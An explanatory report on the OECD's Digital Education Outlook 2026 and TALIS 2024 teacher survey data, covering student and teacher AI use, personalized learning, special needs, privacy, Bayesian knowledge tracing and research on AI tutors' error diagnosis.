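# Personalized learning, special education and privacy in the OECD's January 2026 assessment of AI in schools

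## What did the OECD publish in January 2026, and what is it based on?

In January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026* (the Outlook), a book of some 240 pages about generative AI in education (OECD, 2026). Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. The book's main message is that students can do a task well with such a tool and still learn little from it, and that how much they learn depends largely on whether the tool, or the teacher who sets the task, has a clear teaching purpose. The OECD is a Paris-based organization of mostly high-income countries that gathers comparable statistics and advises governments on policy. In education it is best known for PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds whose 2025 results came out in September 2026, and TALIS, a survey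 of teachers and school principals last run in 2024.

The OECD published the 2026 Digital Education Outlook on January 19, 2026. It held a two-hour online launch event on January 20, according to its *Launch of the 2026 Digital Education Outlook* (2026).

### Authors, structure and method

The Outlook comes from the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI), a research center in the OECD's education directorate. Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, an economist there, led the project and edited the book. He and the analyst Quentin Vidal wrote the opening overview. Outside academics wrote seven of the thirteen chapters. Four more are interviews that Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal conducted with researchers, and Vincent-Lancrin wrote the last chapter with Dominique Guellec. Korea and England helped fund the project. The book carries the usual notice that its opinions do not necessarily reflect the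 official views of member countries.

The overview is followed by a long review of research on skills and assessment, by Dragan Gašević of Monash University and Lixiang Yan of Tsinghua University. Part 1 (chapters 3 to 6) is about students and covers tutoring by dialogue, group work, creativity, and ways to use AI in schools with little equipment or connectivity. Part 2 (chapters 7 to 10) is about teachers and covers how they might divide work with AI, how they keep control of it, and which assistants and planning tools exist. Part 3 (chapters 11 to 13) covers administration, standardized tests and scientific research.

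The book's contributors gathered published studies and added expert opinion and descriptions of prototypes. The OECD ran no new experiment for it. The strongest studies are randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group so that researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the treatment. Researchers often report results as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups in standard deviations of the outcome. The OECD follows the convention that an effect below 0.2 is small and one between 0.2 and 0.6 is medium. Chapter 8 comes closest to first-hand data. In it, Paraskevi Topali, Alejandro Ortega-Arranz and Inge Molenaar describe how they designed a classroom chatbot with teachers and students.

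Several contributors write about tools they built. Ryan Baker and colleagues use their own teaching assistant, JeepyTA, as the case study in chapter 9. Dorottya Demszky, whom the OECD interviewed for chapter 10, is a co-author of the Tutor CoPilot trial, which produced one of the most favorable results in the book. Some of the most detailed accounts therefore come from people with a stake in the product, which is common in a young field and does not make the findings wrong.

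Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal acknowledge the other limits. They write that most current results come from very short interventions rather than repeated use over a longer period, and many of the studies are too small to support firm conclusions. The technology studied was also aging when the book appeared. The most important trials, in Türkiye, Nigeria and the United States, used tools built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

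### The basic terms

The OECD sorts AI tools by whether they are generative or of the older kind, which predicts, classifies or recommends, and by whether they are made for any use or for education only. This gives four groups, shown here with the OECD's own examples.

| | Non-generative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | Speech-to-text and text-to-speech; note-taking tools; translation software | Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Deepseek and Gemini; image, video and sound generators |
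| **Educational** | Intelligent tutoring systems such as Assistments, Lalilo and PILA; early warning systems; simulations | AI tutors such as Khanmigo, Gauth and Socratic Playground; teaching assistants such as JeepyTA, Coteach and CoTutor |

A general-purpose chatbot is a generative AI tool made for any use. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. Because it works by probability, it can give different answers to the same question on different days, and some answers are plausible but false. Most of these chatbots have a free version, so students can use them at home whether or not their school approves. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal consider this the main difference from earlier education technology, which reached students through their schools.

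An educational AI tool is one that developers have designed or configured only for teaching and learning. The older form, the intelligent tutoring system, estimates what a student knows and chooses tasks and hints to match. Newer generative tools often use the same language models as general-purpose chatbots. Developers either give the model standing instructions, such as to offer hints and withhold the answer, or fine-tune it, which means partly retraining it on material such as good teachers' feedback.

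The label "educational" therefore describes a tool's purpose and is not evidence that the tool works. The OECD's examples include Khanmigo, the nonprofit Khan Academy's tutor, but Gašević and Yan found no published study of its effect on learning when they wrote their chapter. At least one trial was under way in Canada at the time. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal also mention that self-declared educational tools may underperform.

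### How many students use generative AI

The OECD had no authoritative international figures on student use of generative AI when it wrote the Outlook, so it used national surveys. The best for comparing ages is a representative 2024 survey of Swiss 8- to 18-year-olds by Oggenfuss and Wolter. About 8% of primary students said they used generative AI at least once a week, compared with 30% in lower secondary school, 40% in vocational education and about half in general upper secondary school. Including less frequent users, the figure for general upper secondary school is about 70%.

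Surveys in other countries found higher rates of AI use, partly because they used a less demanding measure. Granström and Oppi surveyed about 16,000 students in Estonia and found that 74% of lower secondary and 90% of upper secondary students had used AI tools to support their studies in 2024. In a Vodafone Foundation survey of more than 7,000 people aged 12 to 17 in seven European countries, 48% had used ChatGPT, and almost half of those had done so because a teacher told them to. Among some 23,000 university students surveyed in Germany, 94% used AI in 2025, and 65% used it weekly or daily.

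The OECD also compares American surveys to show growth in students' use of AI. In 2023, between a quarter and a third of secondary students had used generative AI for schoolwork. In 2024, close to half of middle and high school students reported some use of AI tools, and in 2025, 68% of those aged 15 to 17 used chatbots. Use has clearly grown, but how fast is less certain, because the surveys asked different questions and the last one did not ask about schoolwork alone.

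Two later figures are consistent with the Outlook. In the PISA 2025 results, almost daily use of AI was still "relatively uncommon", at less than 20% of students, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education in Europe* (2026) cites Eurostat data showing that four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for formal education in 2025. Weekly use is a much looser test than almost daily use, and the Eurostat age group includes people who have left education.

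In the Vodafone Foundation's survey, 56% of students used AI outside school to get information, 45% to have terms and concepts explained, and 31% to get complete solutions to tasks. Personalized teaching is a major hope for the technology, but only 29% used interactive content that adapted to them, and 20% had AI draw up a personal study plan or track their progress. Vincent-Lancrin (2026) said in a keynote talk that students, on their own, treat generative AI more as an augmented search engine than as an interactive tool.

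### Four subjects, very unequal space

**Personalized learning** is teaching whose content, pace or help fits what an individual student knows and needs. It is the most prominent hope in the book. In his editorial, Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, lists it first among the benefits for students, including those in places with poor infrastructure. According to the overview, older tutoring systems are effective on the whole, but they follow rules written in advance by their designers and cope badly with unexpected questions. A language model can respond to such questions, rephrase an explanation and adjust the difficulty, but the hard part is making it teach well and not merely converse well. Chapter 3 is entirely about such tutors, and they take up a good part of chapters 1 and 2. The achievement gap, meaning the difference in average results between groups such as rich and poor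 students, gets less attention, although Gašević and Yan warn that AI tutoring may benefit some groups more than others.

**Special education needs** are formally identified needs that arise from a disability or disorder affecting learning. No chapter is about them, and the executive summary does not mention them, but the overview has two short passages on them. In one, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal note that non-generative AI is already part of assistive technology, meaning devices or programs that help people do things their disability makes difficult, such as text-to-speech for someone who cannot easily read print. In the other, they use TALIS data to report that primary teachers who use AI are often more likely than their lower secondary colleagues to use it to support students with special needs. They add that this may or may not involve generative AI. A separate OECD working paper from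 September 2025, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support students with special education needs*, covers the subject more fully.

**Privacy** also has no chapter and is missing from the executive summary. It appears mainly as a condition for policymakers and developers to meet. Cormann lists data privacy among the risks they must manage, along with access, ethics and bias. The overview makes respect for privacy and data protection a minimum requirement for any educational AI tool. An annex on national policies adds some concrete cases, such as Japan's warning to schools against entering personal or sensitive data into generative AI systems. But the overview's six closing take-aways omit privacy, and Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal do not examine in the overview what a chatbot company records about a child or what has gone wrong in practice.

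The OECD gives far more space to harm to thinking skills than to any other risk. It worries about cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, and above all about the loss of metacognition, which means planning, checking and judging one's own thinking while learning. Students who take a finished answer from a chatbot may skip all of this, a habit some researchers call "metacognitive laziness." The OECD discusses the problem in the executive summary, a long section of the overview and chapter 2. It adds that teachers may lose professional skills if they leave too much planning and marking to AI. The first of the six take-aways is that success at a task with generative AI "does not automatically lead to learning."

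The imbalance is probably partly due to the method. A review can weigh only what researchers have studied. A two-week trial can easily measure test scores before and after students use a chatbot, but it is much less suited to studying a leak of student data or a benefit to a small group of children with very different disabilities. The Outlook's brief coverage of these subjects is therefore poor evidence of how much they matter.

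### The coverage in January

News organizations narrowed the message further. In Ireland, RTÉ's *Warning over uncritical AI use in education* opened with the danger to critical thinking and quoted the book's phrase "mirage of false mastery," which describes impressive AI-assisted work that hides undeveloped skills. The German news agency dpa reported that AI may hinder learning and lead to laziness, in a story that The Sunday Guardian in India ran as *Better results, less learning* (2026). In Istanbul, Atagün's *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* focused on an experiment in Türkiye in which students did better in practice with a chatbot and then did worse without it. None of the three mentioned privacy or special needs. Mexico Business News's *OECD: Generative AI Reshapes Education Systems* (2026) differed in tone, beginning with new ways to personalize learning and covering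 the warnings afterwards.

Press coverage reflected the OECD's own publicity. The OECD's January blog post, *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026), also concentrates on lost effort and the promise of purpose-built tools, and doesn't mention privacy or disability. The publicity did make one claim more strongly than the overview does. On its web page for the Outlook, the OECD states that educational tools, or tools used with a teaching purpose, "tend to show sustained improvements in learning," and dpa repeated this as a finding of lasting gains. In the overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal call the favorable studies promising but add that the evidence "is limited and often lacks statistical power."

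## What did the 52 percent of teachers say about AI?

On average across OECD countries, 52% of lower secondary teachers agreed that AI "enables teachers to adapt learning material to different students' abilities." The figure comes from the OECD's 2024 TALIS survey, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. The statement doesn't mention disability or special education needs. Students differ in ability even in classes where nobody has a formally identified need, so a teacher who agreed may have been thinking of an easier and a harder version of the same worksheet. It is therefore wrong to quote the 52% as teachers' opinion of AI for special needs. The OECD asked only teachers who already used AI about that, in a separate question.

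The 52 percent figure looks sound. *Teaching for today's world*, the chapter of the OECD's TALIS results that covers technology, cites the statement as an example of a benefit of AI. Most of the other percentages in Education International's article match the OECD's, but the article's figure for how many teachers use AI does not.

### How the OECD surveys teachers

The OECD has run TALIS since 2008, and the 2024 round was the first to cover teachers' use of AI. According to the web page for the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024*, 280,000 educators in 55 education systems responded. An education system is a country, or a territory such as Shanghai that takes part separately. The full report, the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025), explains that each system surveys a representative sample of about 4,000 teachers from 200 schools. The main results are for lower secondary teachers, though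 some systems also survey primary or upper secondary teachers. In Singapore, the survey ran from April to August 2024, according to Chan, in *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers*. Chan counts 194,000 teachers across the 55 systems, probably because that number leaves out the other levels of schooling.

The OECD average is the unweighted mean of the national percentages, so Iceland counts as much as the United States. The 52% figure is therefore an average across countries, and the share of all teachers in the OECD area who agree could be somewhat higher or lower.

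The OECD told teachers that AI is the capacity of computers to perform tasks "traditionally thought to involve human intelligence," such as making predictions, suggesting decisions or generating text. That includes chatbots, but also speech recognition, image recognition and software that analyzes data about students' learning. However, the opening text of the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) reports this result as 37% of teachers using "generative AI," a narrower category than the one teachers were asked about.

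Teachers counted as users if they had used AI at least once in the previous 12 months, in teaching or to help students learn. *How are teachers in Europe using AI in the classroom* (Yanatma, 2025) cites Martina Di Ridolfo of the European Trade Union Committee for Education, who points out that the data do not separate regular users from people who tried a tool a few times.

### Hopes and worries

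The OECD asked teachers whether they agreed with statements about AI, some describing benefits and others problems. The table shows average results for lower secondary teachers, using data from the OECD and Education International.

| Statement about AI | Teachers who agree |
|---|---|
| It enables students to present others' work as their own | 72% |
| It makes inappropriate or incorrect recommendations | 66% |
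| It helps to write or improve lesson plans | 57% |
| It enables teachers to adapt learning material to different abilities | 52% |
| It helps teachers support students individually | 40% |
| It may amplify biases and reinforce students' misconceptions | About 40% |
| It may compromise data privacy and security | About 40% |

More teachers agreed that AI helps them adapt material than that it helps them support students individually, a difference of 12 percentage points. This may be because teachers mostly adapt material before the lesson and can see at once whether a chatbot has produced a simpler text, while agreeing that AI helps with individual support means accepting a larger claim about what happens in class. The wording of survey items can also shift answers.

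Far fewer teachers worried about privacy than about plagiarism, but this is weak evidence about the size of either risk. Teachers read copied homework themselves but seldom see what a software company stores about their students, and they could agree or disagree with the privacy statement without ever having experienced a breach. In 12 of the 15 systems with data for both levels, fewer primary than lower secondary teachers agreed that AI lets students misrepresent others' work, and in ten systems fewer agreed that it may give wrong or unsuitable recommendations.

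The OECD gives different figures for some of these results in different places. Agreement on lesson plans is "around 50%" in the TALIS chapter but 57% on the OECD's web page for the Outlook, a difference too large for ordinary rounding. The 72% on plagiarism appears in the chapter as "seven in ten," which is harmless rounding.

Sources also differ on the share of teachers who use AI. The chapter gives "around one in three," the OECD's country notes give 36%, the Outlook page gives 37% and Education International gives 41%. The 41% figure may be a mislabeled average over all participating systems, including heavy users outside the OECD such as Singapore. The calculations below use 36%, which has the widest support.

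Another ambiguity in the chapter could mislead readers more seriously. When the OECD asked teachers who had not used AI for their reasons, 75% said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it, 48% thought AI should not be used in teaching, and about a third felt overwhelmed by new technology. Some 37% said their schools lacked the infrastructure, according to the OECD's country note on Korea, and 12% said their school did not allow AI. The chapter reports the 48% as "about half of teachers," with no reminder that it covers only non-users. The non-users who object to AI in teaching are closer to three in ten of all teachers, leaving aside any users who also object.

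### What teachers who use AI do with it

The OECD gave a list of possible AI uses only to teachers who had used AI. On average, 35% of them had used it to support students with special education needs, according to *Teaching students with special education needs* by Heewoon Bae, an OECD analyst who works on TALIS. Bae calls this share "quite small." Since 36% of teachers had used AI, it comes to roughly one in eight of all teachers.

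Teachers who used AI were much more likely to use it for preparation than for marking or reviewing data. Of these teachers, 68% used it to learn about or summarize a topic and 64% to generate lesson plans or activities, while 26% used it to assess or mark students' work and 25% to review data on participation or performance. Yanatma gives the complete list for the 22 EU countries in the survey, and Chan gives it for Singapore.

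| Use, as a share of teachers who use AI | EU average | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about and summarize a topic | 65% | 77% |
| Generate lesson plans or activities | 64% | 65% |
| Help students practice new skills in real-life scenarios | 49% | 40% |
| Support students with special education needs | 40% | 16% |
| Automatically adjust the difficulty of lesson materials | 39% | 40% |
| Write feedback to students or messages to parents | 31% | 69% |
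| Review data on participation or performance | 29% | 28% |
| Assess or mark student work | 26% | 34% |

In both Singapore and the EU, about one teacher in eight has used AI for students with special needs. Only 16% of Singapore's AI-using teachers have done so, but three-quarters of its teachers use AI, compared with 32% in the EU. Singapore's additional users mostly apply it to other tasks, above all writing feedback and messages, for which the education ministry supplies a tool. Singapore's teachers are also less likely to feel they can design suitable tasks for students with special needs (38%, against an OECD average of 62%).

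The share is 25% of AI-using teachers in Belgium, according to the OECD's country note, and 9% in Korea. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the teachers had a student with identified needs that year. Teachers with no such student are counted in the total, though they had little reason to use AI for this purpose. The item also covers activities as different as rewriting a text in simpler words, drafting a support plan and setting up speech recognition for a student who cannot type.

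Fewer primary than lower secondary teachers use AI, but the Outlook finds that in nearly half of the systems with data on both levels, the primary teachers who use it are more likely to use it for special needs. The difference was largest in France, at 36 percentage points. France also had the lowest AI use in the EU, at 14% of lower secondary teachers. If its sample was of the usual size, the lower secondary figure in this comparison is based on about 560 teachers. The difference is in the opposite direction for upper secondary teachers, whose share in Croatia was 19 points lower than that of lower secondary teachers.

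Bae reports that in over a third of systems, teachers were more likely to use digital tools for individualized instruction and assessment if more than 30% of their class had special needs. Most systems showed no significant relationship. These findings cover digital tools in general, but a more consistent link might be expected if AI were already an established aid for these students. The demand for help is clear, since one in three teachers works in a school short of staff trained for special needs.

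### Why agreement is not evidence of an effect

At least 16% of all teachers agreed with the statement without having used AI in the past year, since 52% agreed and only 36% had used it. They may still be right. A teacher can watch a colleague produce three versions of a text in a minute and reasonably conclude that AI makes adaptation possible. But a teacher can agree that AI "enables" adaptation without believing that the adapted material is accurate or that students learn more from it. Many teachers evidently held both views, because 66% of all teachers agreed that AI makes wrong or unsuitable recommendations.

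The OECD's TALIS results consist entirely of what teachers and principals report about themselves and their schools, so they can't show an effect on learning, which would take a controlled trial. In the full report, the OECD lists the usual weaknesses of self-reported data: people in different cultures use answer scales differently, some give the answer they think others approve of, and teachers may understand the same words differently. It therefore advises caution in comparing countries directly.

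That advice matters here because the national results differ widely. In France 18% of teachers agreed that AI helps with lesson plans, compared with 91% in Viet Nam. Teachers in the two countries may work with different tools and curricula, but official attitudes probably explain part of the gap. Where a ministry promotes AI, agreeing is the expected answer. Nonresponse also adds uncertainty in a few places. *TALIS 2024* (Borthwick, 2025) reports that 69% of New Zealand's teachers had used AI, nearly twice the OECD average, but that only 51% of the sampled schools at that level took part. The country's education ministry checked the sample for bias and judged it representative.

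On average, 38% of teachers had covered AI in their professional learning during the previous year, from 9% in France to almost 76% in Singapore. Systems that train more teachers also have more teachers who use AI, but this country-level correlation doesn't show whether the teachers who took the courses are the ones using the tools. A government that favors AI may both pay for courses and buy the software. The OECD's Ruochen Li, quoted by Yanatma, describes only a relationship between countries, while Education International's article goes further and presents it as a sign that teachers are not using AI on their own.

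In every system, teachers with a better opinion of digital tools were more likely to use them for individualized instruction, even after the OECD allowed for differences in age, gender and school. A good opinion may lead teachers to use the tools, but it may also come from having used them successfully. The 52% is a better guide to how readily teachers will try AI for adapting material than to what their students will gain.

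### Since 2024

The survey is more than two years old, and the teachers who answered it were judging the AI tools of 2024. France's very low figures may be among the most dated, because the country began nationwide AI training in its public schools in 2025, after the fieldwork.

In a newer US survey by the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The gap between 85% and the OECD's 36% does not measure growth, because the OECD figure is an average across many countries and comes from a different questionnaire.

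School rules have lagged behind. Four in five US students use AI for schoolwork, while half of schools have no policy on it, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026). Internationally, only 14% of the 15-year-olds in PISA 2025 said they never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, The Star reports. The share was almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Viet Nam. Japan was also one of the two systems where fewer than a fifth of teachers used AI in 2024.

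None of these newer surveys includes the statement about adapting material, so they don't show whether the 52% has risen or fallen. TALIS runs every five to six years, so the next round is due in about 2029 or 2030.

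## How does AI adapt teaching to an individual student?

To adapt teaching to a student, software has to collect information about that student, draw a conclusion from it and act on the conclusion. Vincent-Lancrin (2023) describes these steps in *Towards a digital transformation of education*, a chapter of an earlier OECD outlook. A teacher who asks a chatbot for an easier worksheet has already judged what the class needs, and the chatbot only has to write the worksheet. Intelligent tutoring systems have made that judgment themselves for decades. Generative AI is far better than these systems at producing a suitable explanation, but less reliable at working out what a student knows.

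### Intelligent tutoring systems

The designers of an intelligent tutoring system divide a subject into small skills, such as adding fractions with different denominators, and link each task to the skills it requires. The system estimates mastery of each skill separately and typically moves on to a new skill or problem set once the student has mastered the current one, according to *Learning meets Assessment* (2018). The system also helps within a task. For example, Cognitive Tutor, an American mathematics program, compares each step a student takes with a model of how people solve the problem, so it can give a hint about the step causing trouble.

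Developers write the rules in advance, so they must anticipate every possible mistake and prepare hints and feedback for each one. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) calls this an authoring problem. Each new subject needs its own rules.

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from the mid-1990s, is still one of the most widely used ways to estimate mastery, according to Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*. It assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill. Nobody can observe mastery directly, so the software calculates its probability from right and wrong answers. It needs four numbers for each skill:

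- the prior, p: the probability that the student has already mastered the skill
- the slip, s: the probability of a wrong answer despite mastery
- the guess, g: the probability of a right answer without mastery
- the learning rate, t: the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it by the next task

After each answer, the software revises p with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021) give the formulas in *pyBKT*, a paper on a free software library for the method. In simpler notation, with q as the revised probability, they are:

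After a right answer: q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After a wrong answer: q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The software then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the task and the feedback:

New estimate: p = q + (1 − q)t

Suppose the prior is 0.30, the slip 0.10, the guess 0.20 and the learning rate 0.15. The probability that a student has the skill and answers correctly is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The probability that a student lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. After a right answer, q is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and the new estimate is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15, or about 0.71. After a wrong answer, q is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05, and the chance of learning raises the estimate to about 0.19.

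The table continues the example. The last column shows how likely the student is to get the next task right, allowing for slips and guesses.

| Answers so far | Estimate of mastery | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Right | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Right, right | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Right, right, right | 0.99 | 0.89 |

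One error after two right answers lowers the estimate only to 0.68, because the formula allows for a slip. The estimate sets the pace for each student. If the designers set the threshold for mastery at 0.95, a student who starts with three right answers moves on after the third, while a student who starts with an error needs three right answers after it to move on.

The four numbers normally come from records of earlier students' answers. For the skill "Polynomial Factors" on the American platform ASSISTments, Badrinath and colleagues obtained a prior of 0.17, a guess of 0.26 and a learning rate of 0.13. The standard method applies the same numbers to every student, treats skills as independent and assumes that students never forget. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions in later versions. To allow for forgetting, for example, they multiply q in the last formula by 1 − f, where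 f is the probability of losing the skill between tasks.

Neural networks often predict students' answers better than the classical method, although Pradhan and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks on several datasets once the classical method allows for forgetting. It is also hard to tell why a network predicts that a student will fail. The classical method's estimates are less exact than they look, because most software for it gives a single figure, such as 0.71, with no margin of error, and quite different values of the four numbers can sometimes fit the same answers equally well.

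Basic knowledge tracing also does not use what the student wrote, so a typing error and a deep misunderstanding each count as one wrong answer.

### What generative AI adds and what it lacks

In chapter 3 of the OECD's Outlook, Yuheng Li and Xiangen Hu of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University note that a language model can respond to a student's particular wrong answer, whereas older dialogue tutors could stall or give a generic reply when an answer didn't match anything in their script. The model can also change the example, or write for a ten-year-old or someone still learning English.

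A language model has no lasting, checked record of what a student knows unless developers build one. It can use the transcript during a conversation, but later sessions need separate storage. Some general-purpose chatbots save notes about their users, but a note such as "finds fractions hard" is very different from an estimate based on many students' answers, and it does not determine the next task. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that research by Borchers and Shou in 2025 showed that language models still adapt less well than traditional tutoring systems.

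Most AI tutors also wait for the student to ask for help, whereas a traditional tutoring system responds to every answer. Asher and colleagues describe the AI tutors as chatbots in a box at the side of the page, which students can consult before trying a problem and ignore after getting it wrong.

Chatbots usually answer the questions they are asked, which is often unhelpful in teaching. In a hypothetical example, a student adds 1/4 and 1/2, gets 2/6 and asks whether this is right. A chatbot with no teaching instructions might reply, "Not quite. One half is two quarters, so the answer is 3/4." The student copies 3/4 and may well make the same mistake in the next task. A chatbot instructed to withhold the answer might ask, "Is 2/6 more or less than a half?" When the student says it is less, the chatbot points out that one of the two numbers was already a half and asks whether the total can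 be smaller than that. The student then works out that a half is two quarters and gets 3/4. The chatbot sets 1/3 + 1/6 next to check whether the student can do it alone.

Both replies are mathematically correct, but the tutor's questions address a specific error, adding the tops and bottoms of the fractions separately, and let the student correct it.

### How the Socratic Playground works

Li and Hu's main example in chapter 3 is the Socratic Playground, a prototype tutor that runs on GPT-4 and that Hu helped develop. Its predecessor, AutoTutor, compared a student's typed answer with lists of correct ideas, called expectations, and common misconceptions, then chose a scripted hint. The Socratic Playground keeps both lists, but GPT-4 makes the comparison and writes the replies. Li and Hu explain the system in the chapter and its annex, and Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) published a full set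 of instructions for it in *Generative AI in Education*.

The designers give the model a long prompt in JSON, a format that arranges text under labels. The model must act as a tutor, present a scenario of about 100 words and ask a thought-provoking question about it. It must also list the points that a good answer should contain and the misconceptions to watch for. Each item has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights in each list add up to 1. In one scenario, a car hits a wall at 30 miles per hour, and the student has to explain the role of seatbelts. A good answer mentions that a belt spreads the force over a larger area of the body and makes the stop last longer. A typical misconception is that belts do more harm than good.

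On every turn, a separate program called the Dialog Manager assembles a new prompt for GPT-4 from the teaching instructions, the recent conversation and the student's latest answer. It can also add the misconceptions found so far or a passage from a trusted text. Including the instructions each time helps keep GPT-4 on the subject.

According to the annex, someone prepares the lists for each topic in advance, but in the printed prompt the model writes them itself. If it misunderstands the topic, its marking scheme will be wrong too.

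To judge an answer, the model sorts what the student has written into correct points and misconceptions, each either new or repeated. It can give partial credit when the meaning partly matches. The overall score is the credit for correct points minus the deduction for misconceptions, and the exercise ends when the score exceeds 0.8.

Suppose the three expected points have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A student who makes only the first two scores exactly 0.8 and has to continue. If the answer also contains a misconception with a weight of 0.3, the score falls to 0.5.

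Such a score resembles the estimate in Bayesian knowledge tracing, but it has a weaker basis because it comes from the model's reading of one conversation, not from records of how other students learned. When an answer matches neither list, Hu and colleagues instruct the model to "apply your best judgment."

The system asks questions by default and gives explanations mainly when the student requests them. The table combines the printed instructions with the Outlook's description.

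| Situation | Next move |
|---|---|
| The answer matches an expected point | Positive feedback and a hint or question that goes deeper |
| The answer contains a misconception | Gentle correction and a question about that misconception |
| The student is stuck | A smaller task or a hint |
| The student asks for a simpler explanation | Simpler language or smaller steps |
| The model is unsure of its own answer | A question in place of a statement |
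| The score is above 0.8 | Praise, and a message that the student can stop |

Two students writing about subsidies for renewable energy may therefore have different lessons. The system first asks a struggling student for a single reason, and gives a confident one a counterargument to answer. Li and Hu also suggest fixed rules for difficulty, as in the older rule-based method, such as going back to an easier question after two errors in a row on the same concept. They recommend putting these rules in the Dialog Manager, outside the language model, for reliability.

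Some of these choices have drawbacks. Asking a question when the model is unsure keeps some false statements out of the lesson, but the student cannot tell whether the question has a teaching purpose or covers a gap in the tutor's knowledge. The designers also tell the model to humorously refuse to respond to answers that are too brief or not full sentences. That could shut out students who find writing difficult, and short answers are common. Asher and colleagues report that in a trial of Khanmigo in American middle schools, most student messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

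After each session, GPT-4 summarizes the dialogue and what the student learned, and the system adds the summary to the next session's prompt. This lets the tutor use information from earlier sessions, but the same model both teaches the lesson and assesses what the student learned. Researchers and instructors can check its judgments in a log that shows, for instance, which misconception it attributed to the student.

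The tutoring dialogue is one of five modes. Students can also take an adaptive quiz, watch a discussion among simulated characters, play a quiz game or teach a simulated student who is confused. In the adaptive quiz, they rate their confidence in their answers. In one example, a student rated their confidence in a correct answer about acceleration at 7, the maximum, then switched to a wrong answer and rated that 7 too.

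About 20 teachers and other professionals tried the tutor in a pilot in Hong Kong, and most agreed that its questions helped them think more critically. The pilot had no comparison group, and no schoolchildren took part. Some replies were slow, taking 5 to 10 seconds, and in one session the tutor "reminded" a user of a German energy law that does not exist. The user questioned it, but a less knowledgeable student might have believed it. The developers have since added checks on factual statements.

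### How well do language models diagnose errors?

According to *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), a good reply to a mistake must identify the error, locate it, guide the student without revealing the answer and offer a next step. If the tutor misdiagnoses the error, its guidance may address a misunderstanding the student does not have.

In October 2026 Lee and colleagues tested five open-weight language models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each model examples of mathematical errors and a list of 55 misconceptions to choose from. The best model, in its best setup, chose the right misconception 54.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time, but a tutor that relied on this model would still be wrong almost half the time. The models did best on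 procedural errors and worst on conceptual errors, where students probably most need a good diagnosis.

Detecting a wrong answer and identifying the misconception behind it proved to be different abilities. Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at detecting errors in a mixed set of right and wrong answers, but the worst at naming the misconception, with at most 25.5% correct. Giving the models the whole conversation instead of only the student's last reply did not improve detection. They labeled more answers as wrong, and the share of correct answers they recognized as correct fell from 44% to 20% on average. A tutor with this tendency would often tell students that their correct answers were wrong.

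Lee and colleagues then had the models tutor a simulated student, sometimes with the correct diagnosis and sometimes with a deliberately false one. This made almost no difference to the results, which suggests that if a school combined an accurate diagnostic program with a fluent chatbot, the chatbot might make little use of the diagnosis. The scoring method had a far larger effect on the measured success rate. For the same dialogues, the rate was 42.1% when the simulated student's final answer had to match the expected text exactly and 81.3% when another language model judged whether the student had understood.

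These results are limited because the tutors in the main experiments were much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may well diagnose better, and because a simulated student can't show how much a child would learn. Training models specifically for diagnosis may also help. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) had one model propose possible misconceptions, searched for the closest matches and had a second model rank them. With this training, smaller models could outperform larger commercial ones. When Lee and colleagues tried a version of this method, it raised the weakest model's score from 7.7% to 25.5% but did not improve the strongest model's.

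*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) found that the overall quality of models' replies came close to that of expert tutors. But a clear and encouraging reply can address the wrong problem, and the paper cites earlier work in which human tutors were still better at identifying and correcting errors, especially when the student had misunderstood a concept or the problem had several steps.

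Automatic checks on tutors' replies are not yet good enough to catch all such cases. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which more than 50 teams built programs to rate AI tutors' replies the way human experts did. The results are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. The best score was about 72 for judging whether a reply had identified the student's mistake and 58 for judging whether it offered good guidance. Recognizing which of nine tutors had written a reply was much easier, with a best score of 97.

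Language models may be more dependable for finding patterns across many students than for diagnosing one. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) explores using them to describe common misconceptions in large collections of student responses. A teacher can check a short list of these misconceptions before a lesson, whereas an AI tutor's diagnosis of one student takes effect immediately.

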